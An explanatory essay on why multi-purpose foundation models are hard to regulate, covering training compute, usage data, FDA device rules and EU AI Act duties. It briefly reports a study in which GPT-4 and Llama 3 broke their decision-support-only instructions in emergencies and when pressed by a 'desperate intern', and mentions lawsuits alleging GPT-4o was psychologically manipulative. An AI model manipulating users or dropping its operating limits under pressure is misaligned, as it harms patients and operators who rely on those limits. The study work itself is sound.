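# Multi-functional foundation models: why they are hard to regulate, and how their capabilities and risks grow with training data and compute

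## What a foundation model is and why one model can do so many things

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that a developer trains once on very broad data and that people then use for many different tasks. The chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on foundation models. Most earlier machine-learning models did one job. To catch spam, for example, a team collected examples of spam and trained a model that did nothing else. A single foundation model drafts letters, explains tax forms, translates, tutors children in algebra and finds mistakes in software, and its developer did not plan all of those uses. This ability to do many different tasks is called multi-functionality.

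Foundation models are hard to regulate because most product regulation starts from a product's intended purpose, and these models have no single purpose. Since 2023, governments have responded partly with rules for the models themselves, some of which apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" and defined it as any model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision at scale, that can be adapted to a wide range of further tasks. (In self-supervision, the right answers come from the data itself, with no human labelling.) The definition sets no minimum size, lists no tasks and isn't limited to language. One of the paper's three examples was CLIP, a model trained on images and text together. Bommasani and colleagues considered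 the term "general-purpose model" but rejected it because it hid the fact that such a model is unfinished. The European Union's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI model" instead.

A foundation model is unfinished in that it is only one component of what people use. ChatGPT is an AI system made up of an app with accounts, a standing set of written instructions called the system prompt, a web search tool, and a model that produces the text. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI has run ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5, among others, and adjusted the models and the system prompt in between. Bommasani and colleagues noted that the social effects of a particular system with particular users are easier to reason about than those of a model that could end up inside any number of systems.

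### How developers make one

Making a foundation model starts with pretraining. The developer takes a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and sets those numbers more or less at random. The developer also cuts an enormous body of text into tokens, each roughly three-quarters of an English word. The network takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A training program then looks up the token that did come next and computes the loss, a measure of how bad the prediction was. For a single token the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to that token. The loss is 0.69 if p was 0.5 and 4.6 if p was 0.01. The program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the loss a little smaller, then repeats the process on more text. A large model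 goes through trillions of tokens this way.

The method could grow because ordinary text supplies its own correct answers, so nobody has to label it. Researchers had been reusing models across tasks for at least a decade before, typically by training a model on a large collection of labelled photographs and then adjusting it for another image task. Bommasani and colleagues identify the cost of labelling as the practical limit on that older approach. They also attribute the newer models' power to faster chips and the transformer, a network design that makes good use of chips working in parallel.

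After pretraining, a model only continues text. If asked a question, it may well produce four more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training teaches it to answer instead. Chatterji and colleagues describe the usual methods. Developers fine-tune the model on example requests paired with ideal responses. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, receives scores, and shifts towards the kinds of response that scored well. The scores can come from a second model trained to grade responses or, for tasks such as maths problems, from a program that checks the answer against the correct result. During post-training, developers usually also teach the model to refuse certain requests.

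Using the model after training is called inference, and it ordinarily leaves the parameters unchanged. The model takes in the system prompt and the user's message, produces one token, adds it to the text, and runs again to produce the next.

### Why predicting text teaches so many tasks

A model trained only to predict the next word can learn to translate or write programs because its training text is so varied. Some of that text places a French sentence beside its English version, and a model that can translate will predict the English better than one that can't. Other text contains a worked sum followed by its answer, a patient's symptoms followed by a diagnosis, or a computer program followed by its output. In each case, having the relevant skill lowers the model's prediction error, so the model can learn the skill without the developer ever specifying it. The same set of parameters has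 to serve for all of the text, so patterns that help in many places, such as grammar, cause and effect, and who knows what in a story, are especially useful to encode.

Chatterji and colleagues explain this in statistical terms. Pretraining gives the model a compact internal representation of what text means, and post-training fits a function on top of that representation. A fairly modest set of example answers is enough for post-training because pretraining has already supplied most of what the model needs.

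This explains why broad skill is possible, but not which skills a given model will have. The standard example is the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, language models that OpenAI released in 2019 and 2020. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. With GPT-3, a user could set a new task by describing it in the prompt or giving a few examples. If the prompt is "sea: mer, bread: pain, house:", the most likely continuation is "maison". This involves no further training, so the model's parameters stay the same. Researchers call this in-context learning, and Bommasani and colleagues stress that OpenAI had neither trained for it specifically nor expected it. For a regulator, it probably mattered more than the increase in size, because giving a model a new purpose had generally required data and engineering, and now anyone could do it by writing a sentence.

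Today's models still work by producing tokens, but they can also act, because the text they produce can be a command. In an agent, a surrounding program carries out the command in the model's output, such as running code or opening a web page, and feeds the result back to the model as new text. This loop repeats until the task is done or someone stops it.

Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude, reported in June that most use of Claude a year earlier had been conversation and that sessions now increasingly consist of long-running agent work. In its chat products, the median conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that produces a blog post in Claude Code, its tool for agent work, has a single human prompt. Within the company, Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September 2026 and increasingly runs experiments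 and automated safety audits, according to Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Those are the company's own figures, from a filing for a share sale, so they call for some caution. Company data reported in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* also show a limit, with its agents spending around 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

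### What people use them for

The best public measurements of use come from the companies that sell the models. Chatterji and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and two universities, had a language model sort about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 into 24 categories, so that no person read the messages. By the middle of 2025, practical guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice, and health and fitness, made up about 29% of use. Writing and seeking information each made up about 24%, multimedia, such as making images, just over 7%, and technical help around 5%. In June 2025, 27% of messages related to paid work, down from 47% a year before.

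Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, which the team call fairly small. But people were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and 1.9% of that is about 50 million a day. A use can be a small part of ChatGPT's traffic and still be larger than most products built specifically for it.

OpenAI now publishes monthly data on how people use ChatGPT. In September 2026, practical guidance made up 28.1% of messages, writing 21.4% and seeking information 20.2%, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026). *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the same release that coding help was down to 4.6%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2025 ones. The new series puts seeking information at 18.3% for June 2025, while the earlier study put it at about 24% by mid-year,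 even though both used the same classifier prompts. The shares are perhaps accurate to within several points. They also cover only personal accounts, excluding company accounts and the coding agent Codex, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026). OpenAI warns that this probably understates business and technical use.

Use at work is becoming less concentrated in a few activities. OpenAI sorts work messages into 165 kinds of activity, from preparing teaching materials to analysing business data. According to Search Engine Journal, the ten most common made up 56.0% of work messages in early 2025 and 51.1% in the third quarter of 2026, averaged over 74 countries.

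Anthropic's Economic Index, its regular study of Claude use, shows a different pattern. The June 2026 edition sorts conversations by what they produce, using more than 30 categories. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%), while code and technical work of all kinds made up about a sixth. These figures cover the chat product and Cowork, an agent tool for office work, but not Claude Code. Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by occupation instead in a March edition, and found that 35% of those on the Claude.ai website in February matched tasks from computing and mathematical jobs.

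That 35% is far higher than ChatGPT's 4.6% for coding help, though the categories don't match and Anthropic's is wider. The two customer bases probably differ too, since Chatterji and colleagues attribute a similar gap in older data partly to the kinds of people who use each product. Both companies sell models that can write code and plan a holiday. How a model is mostly used depends on who signed up and which product they use to reach it, and that can shift within months without any change to the model.

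### One model under many products

Most people who use a foundation model use it through another company's product. In 2023, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which introduced the term, gave the examples of the language-learning app Duolingo and the bank Morgan Stanley, which both relied on GPT-4. A fault in GPT-4 could therefore affect customers of two very different businesses.

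More and more applications rely on the same few models, a trend Bommasani and colleagues call homogenization. In 2021 they observed that almost all of the best language-processing models were adapted from a handful of foundation models such as BERT, which Google had developed and was also using in its search engine. An improvement to the base model benefits every application built on it, but those applications also inherit its defects. If the base model links certain names with crime, a tool for screening job applicants and a tool for summarising police reports may both do so, even though the firms that built the tools did not introduce the fault.

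Products built on a foundation model can inherit its defects. How much they inherit is an empirical question, and "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" (2021) mostly argued the point rather than measuring it. A firm that builds on a model can filter its outputs or train some faults away, but it can also fail to notice them. Homogenization, the reliance of many products on the same model, certainly changes the pattern of failure. A hundred firms using one model can all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas firms using separate models make different mistakes, which tend to come to light one by one. It is also hard to find out which firms share a model. Stanford CRFM pointed out in 2023 that no system existed for tracking which products depended on which model.

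### How to count training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition of two numbers. A good approximation for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

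The 6 is roughly the number of operations training takes per parameter per token. To make a prediction for one token, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The training program then runs back through the network to work out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 more operations. The formula ignores some smaller computations, and for models that use only part of the network for each token, N should count only the parameters in the active part. The formula covers only pretraining, so reinforcement learning needs a separate count.

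Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the dimensions of Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind described in 2022:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

A chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second, and that uses 40% of its capacity for useful work, would need about 47 years for this. A thousand such chips would need 17 days.

Inference takes little compute compared with training, at about 2 operations per parameter per token. A 500-token answer from the same model takes around 7 × 10^13 FLOP, so the training run used as much compute as about 8 billion answers. At its mid-2025 traffic, ChatGPT would produce that many answers in a little over three days. This partly explains why developers build one model that takes a lot of compute to train and look for as many uses for it as possible.

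The table places some well-known models on the scale. Where a developer has published both parameters and tokens, anyone can calculate the figure. For many of the largest models, the developer has published neither, so the figure is an outside estimate, often by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks training runs.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
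|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3 × 10^23 | Developer's figures |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10^23 | Developer's figures |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta, 2023) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10^23 | Developer's figures |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 2 × 10^25 | Outside estimate, cited by Stanford CRFM |
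| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 4 × 10^25 | Developer's figures |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | about 5 × 10^26 | Outside estimate, Epoch AI |

Each additional power of ten is a tenfold increase. If the estimate for Grok 4 is right, it took well over a thousand times the compute of GPT-3, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would take twice as much as Grok 4. The compute thresholds in current laws fall inside this range, so the legal status of some models depends on numbers that outsiders can only estimate.

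### Capability, hazard and risk

A capability is something a model can do, such as finding exploitable flaws in software. That capability is also a hazard, meaning a capability or behaviour that could cause harm, because intruders need the same skill. Many capabilities, such as converting a recipe to metric units, are hardly hazards, and some hazards are failures of skill, such as inventing court cases. Risk is how likely and how severe the harm is, and it depends on facts outside the model, including who uses it, on whose software, and with what safeguards. A bank that runs a flaw-finding model on its own code and fixes what it finds has probably made its customers safer. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, the hazard stays the same but the risk changes a great deal, because anyone who downloads them can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

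One question for regulation is how to regulate a model with so many uses. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, compare a foundation model to a Swiss army knife. For a tool with one function, such as a scalpel or a program that classifies tumours, a regulator can often specify in detail what a good one looks like and who may operate it. A foundation model has too many uses for this, and although its developer can foresee many of them, nobody can foresee them all. They add that the harm often can't be determined from the technology alone, since the same kitchen knife can dice a tomato or wound a person.

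The comparison with kitchen knives is limited because knives are all about equally dangerous, while foundation models vary. One model can find serious flaws in a bank's software and another can't, regardless of how anyone chooses to use them. So the other question is whether a regulator can identify the dangerous models in advance, and in particular whether size predicts danger. Compute is an attractive measure because a developer can calculate it before training begins. In 2023 Stanford CRFM accepted that compute reliably predicts how well a language model predicts text, but objected that nobody had shown that it predicts how a model performs on tests for risk, let alone how the model affects society once people use it.

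## Why rules written for a product's purpose do not fit a model with many purposes

The intended purpose that a manufacturer declares for a product usually determines its risk class, the tests it must pass and the regulator that oversees it. If a company sells software for finding tumours on scans, a regulator can tell from that description, without examining the software, that a mistake could be fatal, that a good test would use scans with known diagnoses, and that medical authorities should oversee it.

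Each of these steps is difficult with a foundation model. The developer can truthfully say that the model answers questions and produces text, but a regulator learns almost nothing from that. The regulator then has no basis for choosing a risk class, because the same model can power a tool that screens job applicants and one that sorts email. A strict class would impose duties meant for hiring on the email tool, while a lenient class would exempt the hiring tool from them.

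Tests are hard to design for the same reason. According to National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*, device testing has traditionally checked that a product performs as expected under defined conditions. But people can phrase the same question to a chatbot in many ways and get different answers, and the underlying model's supplier may update it after the product goes on sale. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* describes a similar conflict in European device law. The maker of a medical tool has to define and estimate the tool's risks, but the underlying model keeps general abilities unrelated to the tool's task.

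Too many regulators could be responsible for a model with many purposes. A banking supervisor can examine a lender's chatbot, and a medical regulator can examine a diagnostic tool. If both products run on the same model and share a fault, neither regulator obviously has authority over the model itself.

### How the EU added rules for models

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act classified AI systems by use. A system for screening job applicants could face strict obligations that a spam filter would not. A model that could do both had no clear place in this classification. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) describes how the gap became apparent and how legislators responded.

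The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, and others warned in a public consultation in August 2021 that the draft did not deal with general-purpose AI. That November, Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of member-state governments, suggested treating such AI separately. France took over the chair in 2022 and put forward a proposal to do so. By the end of 2022, the member states had agreed that providers of general-purpose systems should have some obligations. The European Parliament went further in June 2023, with tiered rules specifically for foundation models. Negotiators reconciled the two positions in December 2023, and the resulting law sets duties for all general-purpose AI models and stricter ones for models with systemic risk.

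Uuk recounts this history to rebut the common claim that ChatGPT, released in late 2022, caught lawmakers by surprise. He works for the institute that gave the early warning, so he has an interest in this account, but the dates support it, since the Slovenian proposal came a year before ChatGPT. The dates also suggest that the EU was lucky. Its legislators could add a set of rules for models because the law was still under negotiation. If they had adopted the Commission's text quickly, they would have had to reopen a finished law. They kept the classes based on use and added the new duties alongside them, so the EU now regulates both uses and models.

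### A chatbot that gives medical advice

Medical advice shows the difficulty well because medicine has one of the oldest and strictest systems that regulate products by their purpose. OpenAI says more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week (Nguyen, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health amidst regulatory concerns*). In January 2026 the company launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records and wellness apps. OpenAI says the product is meant to support doctors' care and is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

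US law defines a medical device by its purpose, so a product generally counts as one if it is meant for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such devices. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) explain that the FDA does not regulate most language models because they come with a disclaimer that they are not for medical advice. Two programs could therefore give a patient identical answers, but only one would be a device because their intended uses differ.

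A disclaimer may not be enough to keep software outside FDA oversight. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns companies that labels, marketing claims or the way software functions can also bring it under that oversight. Still, whether the FDA regulates a product depends heavily on wording. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, tells makers of wellness products to check that their claims mention only general wellness and no specific diseases.

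Congress has also excluded some software for health professionals from the definition of a device. The FDA revised its interpretation of that exclusion on 6 January 2026, without seeking public comment, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out, and issued another version on 29 January. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software has to meet four conditions to qualify:

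- It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors.
- It works from medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's judgement with recommendations, and does not replace or direct that judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software.

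Suppose a doctor uses a general chatbot at work. She asks for a ranked list of treatments for a patient with an irregular heartbeat, and software for that task can qualify for the exclusion. She enters one blood glucose result, which counts as medical information. Then she uploads a week of readings from a glucose monitor, which the FDA counts as a pattern, so software for reading them is a device. If she uploads a phone photo of a rash, software for analysing it is also a device, because any image that software analyses for a medical purpose counts as a medical image. When a patient collapses, she asks what to do. Software for that decision does not qualify for the exclusion either, because she has no time to check its reasoning. A company that makes software for just one of these tasks can work out its legal position in advance, but the chatbot does all of them in one window.

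The exclusion doesn't apply when a patient asks instead of a doctor. The FDA treats software that gives medical recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device, although it chooses not to enforce the requirements for some functions it considers low-risk. ChatGPT Health responds to patients, so its regulatory status depends largely on whether one accepts OpenAI's account of its purpose.

The January revision makes the answer depend even more on the individual question. A program that gives a doctor one specific recommendation, such as a particular antibiotic, would normally fail the third condition. The FDA now says it will not enforce the rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. But, as National Law Review observes, it does not explain how it will decide when only one option is appropriate. The FDA and the maker of a tool that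 recommends antibiotics could perhaps settle this once, but with a chatbot it could come up again with every question.

Weissman and colleagues tested whether instructions could keep a general model from acting as a regulated medical device. They told GPT-4 and Llama 3 to act as decision support in a doctor's office, giving only supporting information and never directing a professional's judgement. In each of five clinical settings, they asked first about preventive care and then about an emergency, such as cardiac arrest, a stroke or an opioid overdose. Finally, they pleaded with the model while posing as a desperate intern who did not know what to do. They ran every sequence five times, giving 25 replies per model for each kind of request, and repeated the experiment with a longer prompt that added 48 examples from the FDA's earlier guidance. The table shows how often the final reply contained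 a specific diagnosis or treatment directive that would make software a device.

| Request | GPT-4, short prompt | GPT-4, long prompt | Llama 3, short prompt | Llama 3, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Desperate intern | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The 48 examples did not change the overall rate in emergencies, and the trick with the intern was hardly needed. This is a small experiment on two models from 2024, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. Weissman and colleagues also judged all the advice clinically appropriate. That is hard to reconcile with the replies they list, in which Llama 3 suggests aspirin for anaphylaxis and for an opioid overdose, neither of which aspirin treats.

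The more lasting difficulty is that following the rule may produce a worse reply. GPT-4 advised giving naloxone for the overdose, which is what any bystander who has some should do. A model that withheld this advice would have followed its instructions, but someone might have died. Weissman and colleagues note that US rules have no category for software that helps a bystander.

European regulators have approved at least one medical tool that runs on a general model. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that Prof Valmed, which uses a ChatGPT model to search curated guidelines and medical literature, was approved in 2025 as a moderate-risk device. So a foundation model can fit the regulatory system once somebody declares a medical purpose for a product built on it. In the United States, MedTech Dive reports, no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, while the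 number of consumer tools grows. A company that disclaims a medical purpose can reach hundreds of millions of people without producing the evidence required of a company that declares one.

Some lawyers and researchers would therefore disregard the disclaimer. Martin and Peile, in *AI in Medicine*, argue that the real intended use of ChatGPT Health includes diagnosis from symptoms, so the FDA should intervene. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (2025) argues the same for models that act as therapists. The argument is strong for a product with "Health" in its name but weaker for ordinary ChatGPT, which would count as a medical device, a legal adviser and a tutor all at once. Device status also doesn't guarantee good evidence. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 903 AI devices that the FDA had approved by August 2024, in which 24% of the devices had no clinical performance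 study and only 2% of the investigations were randomised trials.

The FDA has started to rethink its approach. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper that sorts AI functions by how far they direct users or act on their own, and by how much harm a wrong output could do (Covington, 2026). The agency acknowledges that open-ended inputs make it harder to confine a product to its intended use (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*). It is also considering whether a "talk to your doctor" notice makes advice to a patient any less directive, a question that applies directly to today's chatbots. The paper changes no policy, and the agency leaves open whether it would need new legal powers (FDA web page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*).

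By November the FDA had received hundreds of comments (Reuter, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, 2026). In one of them, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the two-part scale but wants the FDA to exclude software that does not meet the statutory definition of a device. Such an exclusion would probably leave the regulatory status of a general chatbot unchanged if its maker disclaims medical use.

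### Five kinds of rule

The problem in health also arises in law, education and finance. Coglianese and Crum trace it to heterogeneity, their term for the variety in how models are designed, how people use them and what problems result. The same language model may invent court cases and contribute to a teenager's self-harm, but a remedy for one problem does little for the other. Coglianese and Crum consider five kinds of regulation with this variety in mind.

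Prescriptive rules tell a company exactly how to build or use its product. For AI, that could mean a list of permitted algorithms. Coglianese and Crum think this is infeasible because nobody can foresee all of a model's uses and the technology changes too fast. Engineers designed the transformer for language and then found, to their surprise, that it worked well on images, so a rule that tied each design to one task would soon have been out of date. The argument is convincing for rules about design but weaker for other fixed rules. For example, a requirement to store a model's parameters on secure servers makes sense whatever people use the model for.

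Performance standards set a result and leave the method to the company. They work when someone can define a good result in advance and measure it, which is often possible once a company has given a foundation model a single job. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a restaurant that uses a model to pass orders to the kitchen. A regulator could easily set a standard for that. If the restaurant then lets the same model answer questions about allergens, a mistake could kill a customer, and the standard for taking orders would not address that risk.

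The FDA is considering broader performance tests, similar to how hospitals and licensing boards assess doctors. Developers might have to show that a tool recognises urgent cases, stays within its stated purpose and explains its uncertainty. Doctors also do many different tasks, and nobody tests them on every patient they might meet. An examiner can assume that a doctor who handles a hundred varied cases sensibly will handle the next one sensibly, but it isn't clear how far that assumption holds for a language model.

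Disclosure rules can require a company to tell people that they are dealing with AI, or to publish test results, much like a nutrition label. Disclosure costs little and doesn't require the regulator to decide what is acceptable. But someone still has to choose the tests, companies can learn to score well on them without reducing the real problem, and most consumers can't follow the technical reports that developers publish now. Disclosure to experts looks more promising. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA's discussion paper also covers foundation model device master files, which would give the agency information about a model. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that such a file would not authorise any medical use, and that the maker of each device would still have to prove it safe and effective.

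Liability lets people who suffer harm sue for it afterwards. This is a great advantage with a multi-functional model, because nobody has to predict the harm. Nguyen describes seven lawsuits in California that include claims of wrongful death and allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite warnings that it was psychologically manipulative. Any rulings will come too late to prevent the deaths. Coglianese and Crum add that a claimant may struggle to show who is responsible, since the fault could lie with the model's developer, the firm that adapted it, the source of the training data or the user. Many claims also depend on whether the harm was foreseeable, which is hard to establish for a model whose behaviour surprises even its developers. Very strict liability, on the other hand, discourages useful products along with harmful ones.

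Coglianese and Crum prefer management-based regulation, which requires a company to manage its own risks systematically. The company has to investigate how people may use its model, write a plan for finding and reducing the dangers, carry it out, record the results and revise the plan as it learns more. The regulator doesn't need detailed knowledge of every model, and the rules don't go out of date when a new use appears. Food producers already follow rules of this kind. Each plant identifies the points where contamination could enter and monitors them.

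One objection is that this leaves companies to judge their own compliance. A developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to write an undemanding plan and then report that it has followed it. To address this, Coglianese and Crum propose routine audits by government or independent auditors, and emergency audits if a dangerous defect is discovered. They also warn that companies may make less effort if regulators stop paying attention, so they want regulators to have money and expert staff.

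Audits answer only part of the objection. An auditor can check that a company ran the tests in its plan. To judge whether those tests were enough, the auditor needs a performance standard for how safe the model should be, and Coglianese and Crum think regulators will mostly be unable to write one. A food inspector, by contrast, can count bacteria. Coglianese and Crum say that management-based rules have worked in other fields with varied risks, but they cite earlier studies for this and offer no results for AI. Weissman and colleagues consider a related idea for medical AI, in which the FDA would approve the firm instead of each device, and call its guarantees of safety and effectiveness uncertain.

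Even so, their preference seems right for the developers of foundation models, since nobody else can see how people use a model across every field. It seems less right for the narrow products that other firms build, such as a diagnostic tool or an allergen chatbot, because a regulator can measure the results of these products and should probably do so before trusting anyone's plan.

### Regulating uses or models

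Rules for the model itself have critics. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that safety depends mostly on context, which a model usually lacks. A fraudulent email that a model helps to write may look like any other business message. The danger often lies in the attachment or the linked website, which the model has no access to. The best defences are therefore often outside the model, in this case in email filters and web browsers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they extended this into a general case for making society more resilient and relying less on controlling models.

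Coglianese and Crum do not reject rules for models, but they give a good example in favor of rules about uses. A lawyer will probably notice if a chatbot invents a court case, but a prisoner preparing his own case may not. Testing the model alone would not reveal that difference. Rules about uses also have practical advantages. Courts, banking supervisors and medical regulators already know their fields, and a firm that builds a recipe app doesn't have to take on duties because someone else could misuse the same model.

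The best-known case for regulating models came from a white paper on "frontier" models, meaning highly capable foundation models whose abilities could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager's summary of the white paper, describes three problems.

The unexpected capabilities problem is that nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and people keep finding new abilities after release. A rule about uses applies only to uses that someone has thought of. Testing helps, but Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* explains that it can't prove a model lacks an ability. A model that answers honestly in a hundred tests may still lie in other situations, though a single lie would be strong evidence that it can lie.

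Passing such tests gives little reassurance. If a model misbehaves at random with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. A model that misbehaves once in 100 answers has about a 37% chance of passing 100 tests, and one that misbehaves once in 10,000 has a 99% chance. If each of ChatGPT's 230 million weekly health users asked just one question, a fault at that lower rate would still affect 23,000 answers a week. Real faults are often less random and depend on an unusual trigger, which can make them even harder to find. After ChatGPT's release, two researchers found that it defined the word "distribute" when they asked it to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp".

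The deployment safety problem is that a model can cause harm even if neither the developer nor the user wants it to. Developers can't yet specify precisely how a model should behave or make sure that it behaves that way, and users can word prompts to get around its refusals. Anderljung and colleagues add that whether a request is harmful may depend on context the developer can't see. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from the same observation that defences belong outside the model, while Anderljung and colleagues conclude that release needs close oversight. Both conclusions can be right, because a defence outside the model works only where someone has built it. Email has had filters for decades, but a new kind of misuse may have no comparable defence.

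The proliferation problem is that a model takes far more resources to train than to use, so many more people could misuse a dangerous model than could make one. They could steal it, or download it if the developer publishes the parameters. This seems the strongest of the three arguments. Rules about uses depend on people who can be expected to obey them, such as hospitals and employers. Someone who wants to design a chemical weapon is already breaking the law, and another law about how to use AI is unlikely to stop them. Only a few companies can build the most capable models, so a regulator can find them, but it cannot recall a model's parameters once a developer has published them.

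Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft helped write the white paper, and the licensing system it considered could protect such companies from new competitors. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that readers may suspect bias and call the suspicion healthy. They also admit that it was unclear how likely it was that the next generation of models would have such dangerous abilities. They expected the danger to come from models trained with much more compute than any before, an idea that later laws adopted.

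The two sides mostly have different harms in mind. Rules about uses are better suited to unfair hiring, wrong diagnoses from a medical product, or invented citations in legal software. In those cases an identifiable firm chose to use AI for the task, the damage depends on how it did so, and a regulator who knows the field can define good work. Anderljung and colleagues list unfair automated decisions and accidents in safety-critical settings as problems for governments, but they designed their proposals for other problems. Rules about models are better suited to preventing a model from helping people with weapons or with breaking into important software, where the user is the wrongdoer and one success could be a disaster. They also help with ordinary faults that spread from one model into many products, because the developer may be able to fix such a fault once for everyone.

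Medical advice from a general chatbot fits neither approach well. It is too ordinary to count as a dangerous capability, and no hospital or device maker has declared it as a purpose. The company that runs the chatbot is best placed to know how often people ask for such advice and how good the answers are. Yet under a test based on intended use, it can avoid a medical regulator's scrutiny largely by saying that its product isn't meant for medical advice.

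## How duties are divided between the model's maker and those who build on it

The developer of a foundation model knows roughly what data it was trained on, how it behaved in tests and which requests it learned to refuse. The developer usually doesn't know that, say, a recruitment firm has connected the model to a database of job applicants. That firm knows what it uses the model for and whom a mistake would hurt, but it can't inspect the training data and may not notice if the developer updates the model. If the tool marks down applicants with foreign-sounding names, nobody can trace the cause without information from both companies.

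The EU's AI Act divides duties between a model's developer and the firms that build on it. If the developer had every duty, it would have to answer for thousands of products it has never seen, and if downstream firms had them all, each would have to look for faults it cannot repair. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes companies that provide a model, fine-tune it, integrate it into a product or use the product. One company can have several of these roles at once, with different duties for each.

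### Duties that come with the model

In the AI Act, a provider is, broadly, whoever develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name. Since 2 August 2025, providers of new general-purpose AI (GPAI) models have had four main duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* page gives in their current wording. They must:

- keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and give it to regulators on request;
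- give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own legal obligations;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content they used for training.

The Act addresses the split in knowledge between developers and downstream firms mainly by requiring developers to inform those firms. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this information covers the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, its technical specifications, and the origin and curation of its data. A bank could probably learn from it that the model accepts images, but is much less likely to learn how the model rates loan applications from self-employed widows, because the developer has had no reason to test that. The developer can document only what it knows, and nobody yet has some of the information the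 bank needs.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of GPAI models with systemic risk, which the law presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. These providers must evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also report serious incidents, protect the models from theft, and assess and reduce systemic risks. Those risks may stem from a model's development, release or use, according to the text reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55*. A developer therefore has some responsibility for what others do with its model, but only where the possible harm is large enough to count as systemic.

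This is largely management-based regulation, in which a company finds and manages its own risks under supervision. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. The Commission and the member states have confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of GPAI models. The chapter on safety and security applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. It singles out four dangers, which do not include unfair lending or hiring: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation.

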